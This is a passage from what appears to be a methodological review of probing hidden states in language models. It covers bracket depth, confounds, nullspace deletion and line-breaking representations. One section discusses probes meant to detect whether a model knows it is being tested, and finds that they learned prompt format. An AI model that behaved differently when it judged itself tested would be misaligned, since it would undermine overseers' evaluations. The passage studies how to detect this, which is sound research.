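A transformer can count brackets easily. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the *t* tokens so far, its output contains the share of opening brackets and the share of closing ones. Multiplying the difference between the shares by *t* gives the depth. In Jiang's small transformer, all four heads in the first layer did roughly this, with some preference for recent tokens. A linear probe on that layer read the depth with over 99% accuracy.

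Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that a model is counting brackets rather than keeping a stack. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) treats high accuracy on depth and low accuracy on a control task as a sign of "stack-like structures". A follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), reports selectivities between 48.8% and 85.8% and concludes that the hidden states encode stack depth. They may well do so, but in these languages different types of bracket can overlap freely, as in `([)]`, so a model needs only a separate count for each type. A model that keeps those counts would also be expected to show high selectivity.

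To test for more than a count, Jiang probed for the contents of the stack, specifically the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The test used positions where a bracket had just closed and exposed one that had opened at least eight tokens earlier. With two types of bracket, guessing scores 50%. The current token and the position were no help, but counts of each kind of bracket still gave 75%, so Jiang also matched the examples on all these counts and on the last four tokens. The following two strings meet the conditions:

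```
([()()()()
[(()()()()
```

The two examples have the same counts, depth and ending, but the innermost open bracket is square in the first and round in the second. On the matched examples, baselines that used the counts or the last four tokens scored exactly 50%.

Jiang trained three groups of small four-layer models on the same strings. One group predicted the type of this bracket, another predicted the depth, and the third predicted depth reduced to two values, to match the number of bracket types. Half the models were transformers, and half used Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. The table shows how well linear probes read the bracket's type on the matched examples.

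| Model trained to predict | Design | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Bracket type | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Two-way depth | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
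| Two-way depth | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

The perfect scores at layer 4 are unsurprising because that layer feeds the output the model was trained to produce. Layer 3 is more informative: models trained on bracket type score far above chance there, while those trained on depth score at most 0.56. A nonlinear probe recovered nothing more from the models trained on depth. Small models can therefore represent depth almost perfectly while containing little decodable information about what is nested in what.

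The result did not hold for pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared these models at equal accuracy on their training tasks, probes for bracket type scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on every model, regardless of its training target. Larger models may therefore represent bracket type even when they only need depth, but a depth probe can't show whether they do.

In a document, the bracket's type corresponds to the identity of the section that encloses a paragraph. XML is a good test because a paragraph can follow a closed subsection and belong to the larger section around it. A probe that relies only on the most recent heading, or only on the number of open sections, then gives the wrong answer.

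### Skewed labels

Jiang also probed for bracket depth in real Python functions. Jiang calls this label a bracket count because it includes brackets inside comments and quoted text, which don't nest. Deep nesting is rare in these functions. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks, and larger samples didn't add any. Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each value, differed by up to 0.55.

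A probe can have high overall accuracy but low balanced accuracy when most headings are at the same depth. Suppose an invented test set has 900 headings at depth 1, 80 at depth 2 and 20 at depth 3, and a probe gets 890, 40 and 0 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies at each depth, is (0.99 + 0.50 + 0)/3, or about 50%. Always guessing depth 1 would give 90% overall accuracy and 33% balanced accuracy. The probe's overall accuracy is only slightly better than that, and its accuracy at each depth shows that it has learned something about depth 2 but nothing about depth 3.

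Each measure needs its own baseline. For overall accuracy, the baseline is the share of the most common label. For balanced accuracy, it is one divided by the number of labels that occur in the sample, which in Jiang's case would be 1/7 (14%), not 1/16 (6%). Scores at later layers should also be compared with those at the input layer, where probes already reached 85.9% overall accuracy on one of Jiang's Python models and 81.6% on another. Jiang attributes these scores to the skew. A score of 90% at a later layer would therefore be a gain of only 4.1 points on the first model or 8.4 on the second.

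Balanced accuracy can be misleading when a label is very rare. Buchmann and colleagues' test set for tree depth has 2,895 elements at each of depths 1 and 2, 1,639 at depth 3 and only 3 at depth 4. With four labels, those three elements would determine a quarter of the balanced score. Merging depths 3 and 4, or leaving depth 4 out and saying so, would be better.

### Confounds that survive subtraction

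If length or position predicts the label, a researcher may try to subtract its influence from the hidden states. With the hidden states as the rows of a matrix *H*, and the lengths and positions as the columns of *Z*, the usual method is to fit a linear regression of *H* on *Z* and keep what is left over:

*H*_residual = *H* − *Z*β

This subtraction removes every linear relationship with *Z*, but nonlinear ones can remain. Suppose *z* is a heading's length minus the average length, and one number in the hidden state is *z*². If lengths are distributed symmetrically around the average, *z*² has no correlation with *z*, so the subtraction leaves it in place. A linear probe can't use it to recover length, but a nonlinear probe can use it to tell headings of average length from very long or very short ones.

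Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, measured the effect in models that predict the properties of molecules. To find out what the models represent about the arrangement of atoms, Steier first subtracted the composition, meaning the share of each element and the number of atoms, then checked the result by probing for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear probes had an R² of about −0.003, as if the composition had gone, but boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

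The linear result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a linear probe was bound to score about zero. Average mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, and the subtraction removes anything linearly related to those shares. The trees show that most of the information remained after the subtraction.

Subtraction can even add information about the confound. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confound-leakage* with an extreme case, using the label itself as the confound. On data about bank customers, subtraction raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled every feature to remove its information about the label, subtraction still raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

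This can happen because subtracting a yes-or-no confound amounts to subtracting each group's average. If a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other, its new values are −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second, so the decimals now identify the group. Hidden states aren't limited to two values, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leaks with skewed continuous features. A score that goes up after the subtraction is a warning sign, as happened in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* when the researchers removed age, sex and education.

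After a linear subtraction, a linear probe is the safest choice. Anyone who wants to use a nonlinear probe should first check whether the same type of probe can predict the confound from the residuals, as Steier did with atomic mass. Conditional probing avoids the problem by giving the confound to both probes instead of subtracting it.

Matching also works without any subtraction. Steier compared 38,784 pairs of molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms, so composition couldn't distinguish them. The best model's residuals still identified which molecule had the higher value of an electronic property 94.6% of the time. A researcher could compare pairs of headings with the same length and position but different depths.

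### New formats and templates

Testing a probe on a different format can reveal shortcuts nobody thought to control for. Devbunova did this for probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained a linear probe this way on Llama 3.1 8B, then tried it on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on conversational prompts from a test dataset. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

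| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe scores almost perfectly on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but the other two rows show that it had learned the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone but keeping their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was picking up layout rather than tone.

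Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that it learned the purpose of a prompt. That is less certain, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source instead. A better test would hold out a third format.

Rewriting can also introduce new cues. Some of the rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had accidentally filled in. Before Devbunova removed these, the first probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, so the artefact had made the problem look smaller than it was.

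The same design would suit document structure. A researcher could format each paper as Markdown, HTML and plain text, train a probe on one format and test it on the others. Probes sometimes pass such tests. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes for the correctness of a model's answers transferred well between two sets of maths problems, but not reliably from logic problems to maths.

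Publishers' templates are a subtler kind of format. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separate test sets for new documents in familiar templates, documents in unfamiliar templates, and documents from a later period or different scanning conditions. All the papers Buchmann and colleagues used came from one publisher, so their scores correspond only to new documents in familiar templates.

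If a probe's accuracy drops on a new format, the probe may have relied on a shortcut that is now missing, or the model may represent the same structure differently in that format. Training a fresh probe on the new format helps distinguish these explanations. If the fresh probe also fails, and the new format differs only in lacking delimiters, the first probe was probably relying on the delimiters. If the fresh probe succeeds, the structure is still decodable, and the researcher can check whether one probe trained on both formats works on a third.

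## Why can a probe miss structure that the model has?

A probe can also give a false negative, scoring poorly on structure that the model does represent. LED's low score on the sibling task may be one, because the form of the probe made a very high score impossible. Researchers at Anthropic nearly got another when they studied how a model breaks lines. Their first probes found little because they targeted the wrong quantities.

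### Siblings and the linear probe

The linear probe on LED scored 64.93% on the sibling task but 85.68% on parent predecessor. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that combining the information about the two parents is difficult, but a linear probe on two joined vectors cannot do it at all.

The probe computes one score for "yes" and one for "no", and answers "yes" if the difference is positive. Each score adds a weighted sum of the first vector to a weighted sum of the second, so for elements *x* and *y* the difference has the form

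score(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

Now take a document with two sections of two paragraphs each:

```
Title
├── Section S
│   ├── s₁
│   └── s₂
└── Section T
    ├── t₁
    └── t₂
```

Adding up the scores of two sibling pairs gives

score(*s*₁, *s*₂) + score(*t*₁, *t*₂) = *f*(*s*₁) + *g*(*s*₂) + *f*(*t*₁) + *g*(*t*₂) = score(*s*₁, *t*₂) + score(*t*₁, *s*₂)

A perfect probe would give positive scores to both sibling pairs on the left and zero or negative scores to both pairs on the right. The left sum would then be larger than the right, but the equation makes them equal. So the probe must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, whatever the hidden states contain. On a test set made up of such groups of four, no linear probe could exceed 75% accuracy.

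There is a loophole if every pair is in reading order, since (*t*₁, *s*₂) would then never occur. If the hidden states encode the number of each paragraph's section, the probe can take the first paragraph's section number, subtract the second's and add ½. The result is positive only when the numbers are equal. But headings close the loophole. S and T are siblings, as are *s*₁ and *s*₂, while (S, *s*₂) and (*s*₁, T) are not. All four pairs are in reading order, and the same equation applies to them:

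score(S, T) + score(*s*₁, *s*₂) = score(S, *s*₂) + score(*s*₁, T)

Researchers encountered this limit earlier with pairs of words. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) argued in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* that a linear classifier on two joined word vectors can't relate the words to each other and instead learns about each word separately, for example that "animal" is often the name of a category.

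The proof doesn't explain why parent predecessor scored 21 points higher, because a linear probe can't classify (S, *s*₁), (T, *t*₁), (S, *t*₁) and (T, *s*₁) all correctly for that relation either. The gap probably arises because facts about single elements, such as their types, help more with parents than with siblings. They still help somewhat with siblings, because an only child has none, so a probe that recognises some only children can beat 50%. If this explanation is right, the two scores mostly reflect how informative single elements are.

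Results from models with extra information in their input fit this explanation. When Buchmann and colleagues gave LED an embedding for each element's depth and a marker for its type, accuracy on siblings rose only to 69.71%, the best of any version of LED. Siblings always have the same depth, so a probe that could compare depths would reject every pair at different depths. A linear probe can't make this comparison in general, which could explain the small gain. The gain would also be small if most non-sibling pairs had equal depths.

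### Probes that can compare two elements

A bilinear probe avoids the problem because it multiplies the two vectors together. Suppose some matrix *P* extracts a code for an element's parent from its hidden state, and that the codes have length one and are at right angles for different parents. Setting *A* = *P*ᵀ*P* and *b* = −½ gives

*h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ₖ + *b* = (*Ph*ⱼ) · (*Ph*ₖ) − ½

which is ½ for siblings and −½ for all other pairs. A distance probe works too, since ‖*P*(*h*ⱼ − *h*ₖ)‖² is 0 for siblings and 2 for other pairs. If the researcher has already trained Hewitt and Manning's two probes, for path length and depth, no new probe is needed. Two elements are siblings exactly when they are two links apart and at the same depth.

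This flexibility requires more parameters. LED's element vectors have 1,536 numbers, so a full matrix *A* would have about 2.4 million entries, 50 times the number of training pairs. A rank-10 version would need 30,720 parameters, which is more reasonable, but the probe would still need the atomic and random-weights controls.

The proof is about the probe, so it doesn't show that LED represents parents. Rerunning the experiment with a low-rank bilinear probe on the same hidden states would test whether it does. If accuracy rose sharply when LED read the whole document, but not when it read each element alone, the original result was a false negative. If accuracy stayed near 65%, LED may represent siblings poorly.

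### Looking for the wrong variable

Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking by using probes and copying activations between runs, and made little progress. They later identified three mistakes. They did not distinguish the number of characters in the current line from the width of the earlier lines, and trained probes for quantities such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They did not expect the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to represent line width only at newline tokens. They also started by using linear regressions to look for each quantity along a single direction.

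They found the right variables with a method that needs no labels. It breaks hidden states into a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, and traces which features influence others on a particular prompt. In their main example, the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit on the line. Features for the current position and the previous line's width influenced features for the number of characters remaining. These combined with features for the next word to predict a newline.

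The features were still hard to interpret from examples alone, so Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose, rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activity at each character count. Ten features responded to overlapping ranges of the count. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

Once researchers knew to look for the character count, even a linear regression predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). But this score doesn't show that the hidden states follow a twisting curve. The curve appeared when the researchers averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between the averages.

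The extra dimensions seem to help the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two quantities by multiplying their vectors. If each quantity lay along a single direction, the product would grow with both of them and wouldn't peak near the end of the line. Because the quantities lie on curves, a head can rotate one curve to align with the other, so that its attention to the previous newline is strongest just before the line is full. A researcher who kept only the regression's direction would miss these curves.

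The ablation that harmed only newline predictions deleted the curve's subspace from a single early layer, with deletion of a random subspace of the same size as a baseline. To swap the count in the "aluminum" prompt, whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each hidden state *h* with

*h* − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average hidden state at count *c*. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, with a correspondingly smaller count at the earlier token. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

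The model may also count characters from a different place than the one used for the researcher's labels. Code diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, and the text after it may need its own count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to the "@@", and this disrupted the newline prediction. A probe might score badly on such text because its labels give the number of characters since the newline, while the model partly counts from the "@@".

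### Character counts in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the probing on open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear regression on each layer. The last column shows how often a model predicted a newline where one was due.

| Model | Best layer | R² | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
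| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | – |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1% (all Gemma 3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% (all GPT-2 models) |

R² is a poor guide to how well these models break lines. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one is far more accurate. Gemma 3 4B has a much lower R² than Pythia 160M, yet the Gemma 3 models are nearly twice as accurate or better. Gemma 3 4B also seems to track its position in the line better than its R² of 0.491 might suggest, since three dimensions capture 98.2% of the variance between its average hidden states for different counts. The low R² may come from a strongly curved representation, or from noise in individual hidden states that averaging removes.

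In the stronger models, the averages again formed a smooth helix. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the main components of almost any smoothly changing sequence look like waves whose length depends on the range studied. The helix makes about one turn over the 150 characters. Sinii and Balagansky also describe their probing as correlational, since they didn't change the hidden states.

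In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did so with Llama 3.1 8B. Their regression also peaked at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Deleting the count's three main dimensions at that layer sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width they tested, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. This is the best evidence so far that an open model uses a similar representation.

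Todd and colleagues also found a limit to what their probes captured. They fine-tuned the model to make its count follow an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the hidden states, or copying from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement. The fine-tuning must therefore have changed something useful outside the three directions that the probes defined.

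*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same kind of alignment between the curves for current position and target length in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The heads involved also seem to help with other formats, including plain-text tables with equal-width cells.

The pattern may not extend to all document structure. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. The representations formed simple curves when the model could compute the value locally from token identities. They had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning. Heading depth in plain text would probably be one of the harder cases.

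### The wrong token or layer

Haiku represents line width at newlines, and Llama 3.1 70B similarly represents the length of a quoted string at its closing quotation mark. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama prompts with two random quoted strings of equal length, followed by a third. They replaced the activations only at the first two strings' closing quotation marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

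At the last word of a paragraph, a left-to-right model often can't determine that the paragraph is over. The blank line is the first token that marks the end, so information about the whole paragraph may appear only there. Endpoint pooling over the paragraph's own words would leave that token out, so a probing study should also try the delimiter after each element.

The best layer to probe is equally hard to guess. In Sinii and Balagansky's models it ranged from layer 3 to layer 18, and in Lequeu and colleagues' absolute model most of the information about position disappeared at the last layer. Learning a mixture of layers does not always solve this. The mixture for LongT5 may have collapsed onto the last layer because Buchmann and colleagues trained it with a learning rate 100 times higher than LED's.

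### Too little data

Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no task has a true accuracy of 55%. With 100 independent test examples, the standard error is 5 points, so the result will often look like chance. A researcher would need about 800 such examples to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference from chance at the usual 5% significance level, and more if some come from the same document.

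The probe also needs enough training data to find a weak signal among thousands of dimensions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias, attributes failures to a weak signal, too few examples or a curved representation, and recommends treating a bias audit as a question of statistical power. In that study, nonlinear probes did worse than the linear one on real features at the sample sizes typical of audits.

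### Nonlinear encoding

Sometimes a linear probe fails because the property has a nonlinear shape. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months arranged in a circle. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear regression can predict the month's number with an R² of at most 0.63, because December (12) is next to January (1). Linear probes could predict the sine and cosine of the month's angle perfectly. Changing the label can therefore make a linear probe succeed, as it did for the Othello model.

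Syntax is a less clear case. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, modified Hewitt and Manning's distance probe. If *D* is the linear distance ‖*B*(*h*ⱼ − *h*ₖ)‖ between two words, their most successful version uses a distance *d* given by

*d*² = 2 − 2 exp(−*D*² / 2σ²)

White and colleagues tested a nonlinear probe with the same number of parameters as the linear probe. On multilingual BERT, it recovered more of the correct links in grammatical trees in all six languages they tried, with gains from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found that a probe of this type beat the linear one on BERT.

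Their formula undermines this conclusion. Since *d* increases whenever *D* does, the two distances rank all pairs of words in the same order for the same *B*. The algorithm that builds the tree depends only on this order, so it would produce the same tree from either distance. A linear probe could therefore have found every tree that the nonlinear one did, and the gain must come from training that led to a better *B*. White and colleagues note that *d* levels off for distant words, which makes training concentrate on close ones. The linear probe did miss some syntax that BERT represents, but its training explains this better than a nonlinear encoding does.

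A very flexible probe may compute the property itself, so using the most flexible probe available isn't a good response to these problems. To choose between types of nonlinear probe, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that rescaling, rotating or shifting the hidden states shouldn't change what a type of probe can detect. Quadratic probes pass this test because a quadratic function remains quadratic after any such change. Bilinear probes also pass if they include linear terms.

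### What a null result can claim

A null result is easier to interpret if the researcher first checks that the probe can find a signal known to be there. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) ran this check before probing Cloe, a model whose weights take only three values, for the answers to multiple-choice questions. The linear probe scored 100% on artificial data that encoded the answers linearly, and about chance on data that didn't. It then scored 26.19% on Cloe's final layer, where chance was 25%, and 43.76% on Cloe's full-precision teacher model.

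The paper concludes that the information is "substantially absent" from Cloe's representation. The check supports only the narrower claim that a linear probe can extract very little of it from the final layer. Earlier layers might contain more, and a probe that detects a perfect artificial signal could still miss a weak or nonlinear one. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states normally determine the whole text, so a null result can only mean that the information is hard to extract.

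A more demanding check is to add an artificial signal to real hidden states and weaken it until the probe fails, which gives the probe's detection limit. The signal should have the same form as the property. For siblings, the researcher could add the same random vector to all elements with the same parent and a different one for each parent. A linear probe would fail even with a strong signal, which would have revealed the probe's limitation before anyone drew conclusions about LED.

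A model's abilities also affect how to interpret a null result. Haiku breaks lines accurately, so when the first probes found little, it was natural to suspect the probes. A null result is more believable if the model can't do a task that requires the structure.

Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about a linear representation should specify the model, the location in it, the property and the data. A null result should also specify the type of probe and the smallest effect it could detect. For example, a well-supported null result about siblings might read: "We trained rank-10 bilinear probes on 1,500 papers at every layer, both at an element's last word and at the blank line after it. None beat the atomic control by more than 2 points, although the same probes detected an artificial signal worth 2 points."

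## Does the model use the structure that a probe can read?

A probe can pass every control and still decode a property that the model never uses. Researchers first demonstrated this by training models on tasks in which the property could not help. They then began deleting properties from hidden states to see how much worse the model's predictions became. Deletion is difficult, and a common method leaves the property as decodable as before.

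### Information that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present. For one type of recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on only the past tense and 82.9% accurate after training on the same amount of data in mixed tenses, while guessing would score 50%. Results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

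Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also tested networks on artificial strings of letters, with a task that depended only on each string's first letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect whether it was present with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower when the network's vectors were smaller. Training doesn't penalise a network for keeping information it doesn't need, provided there is room. A language model could likewise carry a heading's level through many layers only because nothing removes it.

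### Deleting a property step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from a model's hidden states and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Their tool was iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove unwanted information such as gender from word embeddings. It works as follows:

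1. Train a linear probe with weight matrix *W* to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses, which are the rows of *W*. If there is only one, and *w* is that direction scaled to length one, each hidden state *h* becomes *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. Now *Wh*′ is zero for every input, so the old probe can only guess. (The nullspace of *W* is the set of vectors for which this product is zero.)
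3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states, and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The method needs several rounds because more than one direction usually predicts the property. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear probe still scored 85.0%. The method therefore removes only what linear probes can use, and a language model's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still use what remains.

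Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT, just before the part that predicts words. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Constant guess | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
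| Dependency type | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

They conclude that word prediction depends on the first four properties but not on phrase boundaries, even though a probe can find those boundaries quite well. The result for dependency type is doubtful, because it involved deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful.

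The result for phrase boundaries is also limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it hardly needs phrase structure to copy a visible word. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. It fell to 56.9% after they deleted phrase starts and 56.2% after they deleted phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% after random deletions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries after all. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have used them in earlier layers.

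Random deletion controls for how much a researcher removes, but the directions deleted to remove one property may also hold related properties. Deleting heading depth, for example, would probably remove some information about length and position. In their second control, Elazar and colleagues give the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrain the layer that follows. If the property was all that mattered in the deleted directions, accuracy should recover. It recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech with 12 tags but only to 73.8% for dependency type, so deleting dependency type had removed other useful information.

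### Refitting the probe

Many researchers delete only the direction that a single probe found. They conclude that the model needs the property if performance then drops sharply, and that it doesn't otherwise. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered hidden states.

The models were small four-layer networks of five designs, trained on three tasks: tracking bracket depth, whether the string so far contains an odd number of ones, and the arrangement produced by a series of moves. Jiang trained four copies for each combination of design and task. In 58 of the 60 models, the fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For bracket depth in a transformer, accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted all of the probe's directions instead of one.

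A two-number example explains how this can happen. Suppose *y* is either 1 or −1, and the model stores it twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). A probe can read *y* perfectly from the first number alone, using the direction *w* = (1, 0). Deleting that direction gives

*h*′ = (*y*, *y*) − *y*(1, 0) = (0, *y*)

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. The effect on the model depends on which number its later layers use. If they use the first, performance drops sharply even though *y* is still available. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, even if the model depends on *y* completely. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on the property.

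Jiang then switched to iterative nullspace projection and compared each result with the deletion of an equal number of random directions. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

For instance, if a model falls from 98% to 64% on a yes-or-no task, the relative loss is 34/48, or 0.71. The table shows results for two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned on the tasks, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M. Each figure is an average over four runs, and Jiang deleted at most 256 of the 768 directions.

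| Task | Model | Layers | Probe before | Probe after | Relative loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Pythia | 10–12 of 12 | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Odd or even | Mamba | 23–24 of 24 | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia | 7–11 of 12 | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 21–24 of 24 | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

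On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy by at most 3.6%, and Mamba's by almost nothing. The corrected test reverses the conclusion that these models don't need the property. But the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Most of the deletions were also incomplete, as the probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs in the table. On bracket depth, the probes still scored well above chance, which is 9%. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from a complete deletion.

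The odd-or-even results are less surprising than they look, because Jiang had trained these models to output this property and made the deletions at or near the last layer. Apart from a normalisation step, the model uses a linear classifier to turn the last hidden state into an answer, so if no linear probe can find the answer there, the model is unlikely to find it either. A four-layer transformer trained on bracket depth provides better evidence. Deleting 32 directions after its first layer, with three layers remaining, removed 0.83 of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

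One small Mamba model was an exception on the odd-or-even task. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a fresh probe scored 51.4%, but the model performed the task as well as before. Since the model's answers depend only on those altered hidden states, the information must have survived in a form that the linear probe could not read. A deletion that defeats linear probes therefore doesn't show whether the model needs a property. Jiang notes that researchers have tried to extend the method to nonlinear probes, but the extended version protected against only one type of probe and failed against another.

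### Where a property is readable and where deletion hurts

Jiang also compared the layer with the best probe to the layer where deleting one probe direction reduced accuracy most. On bracket depth, Mamba's best probe was at layer 24, where the deletion removed 0.7% of above-chance accuracy, compared with 46.3% at layer 20. Pythia's best probe was at layer 12, but the deletion reduced accuracy most at layer 8.

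Jiang reports that the two layers differ in every pretrained model, but this holds only for bracket depth. On the other two tasks, both peaks were at Pythia's last layer, and no layer of Mamba stood out clearly from random directions. Even for bracket depth, Pythia's probe is close to its maximum from layer 7 onwards, so the exact position of its peak means little. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang chooses the earliest layer within half a point of the best. By that rule, Pythia's most readable layer is between 7 and 11, depending on the run, a range that includes layer 8. Mamba's gap shrinks to between one and four layers under the same rule. The comparison also relies on deleting single directions, so it shows which layers are sensitive to that deletion rather than which ones depend on the property.

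The vector that software returns for training a probe is not always the one that an intervention changes. For Pythia, a widely used library returns the last layer's hidden state after a final normalisation, while an ablation normally acts before it. A researcher who overlooks this will delete a direction from vectors that the probe was never trained on.

### Deleting less

Deleting hundreds of directions to remove one property can also remove other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which deletes the direction between the average vectors of two groups. One such deletion hid gender in word embeddings from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection, and changed the rest of the embeddings less.

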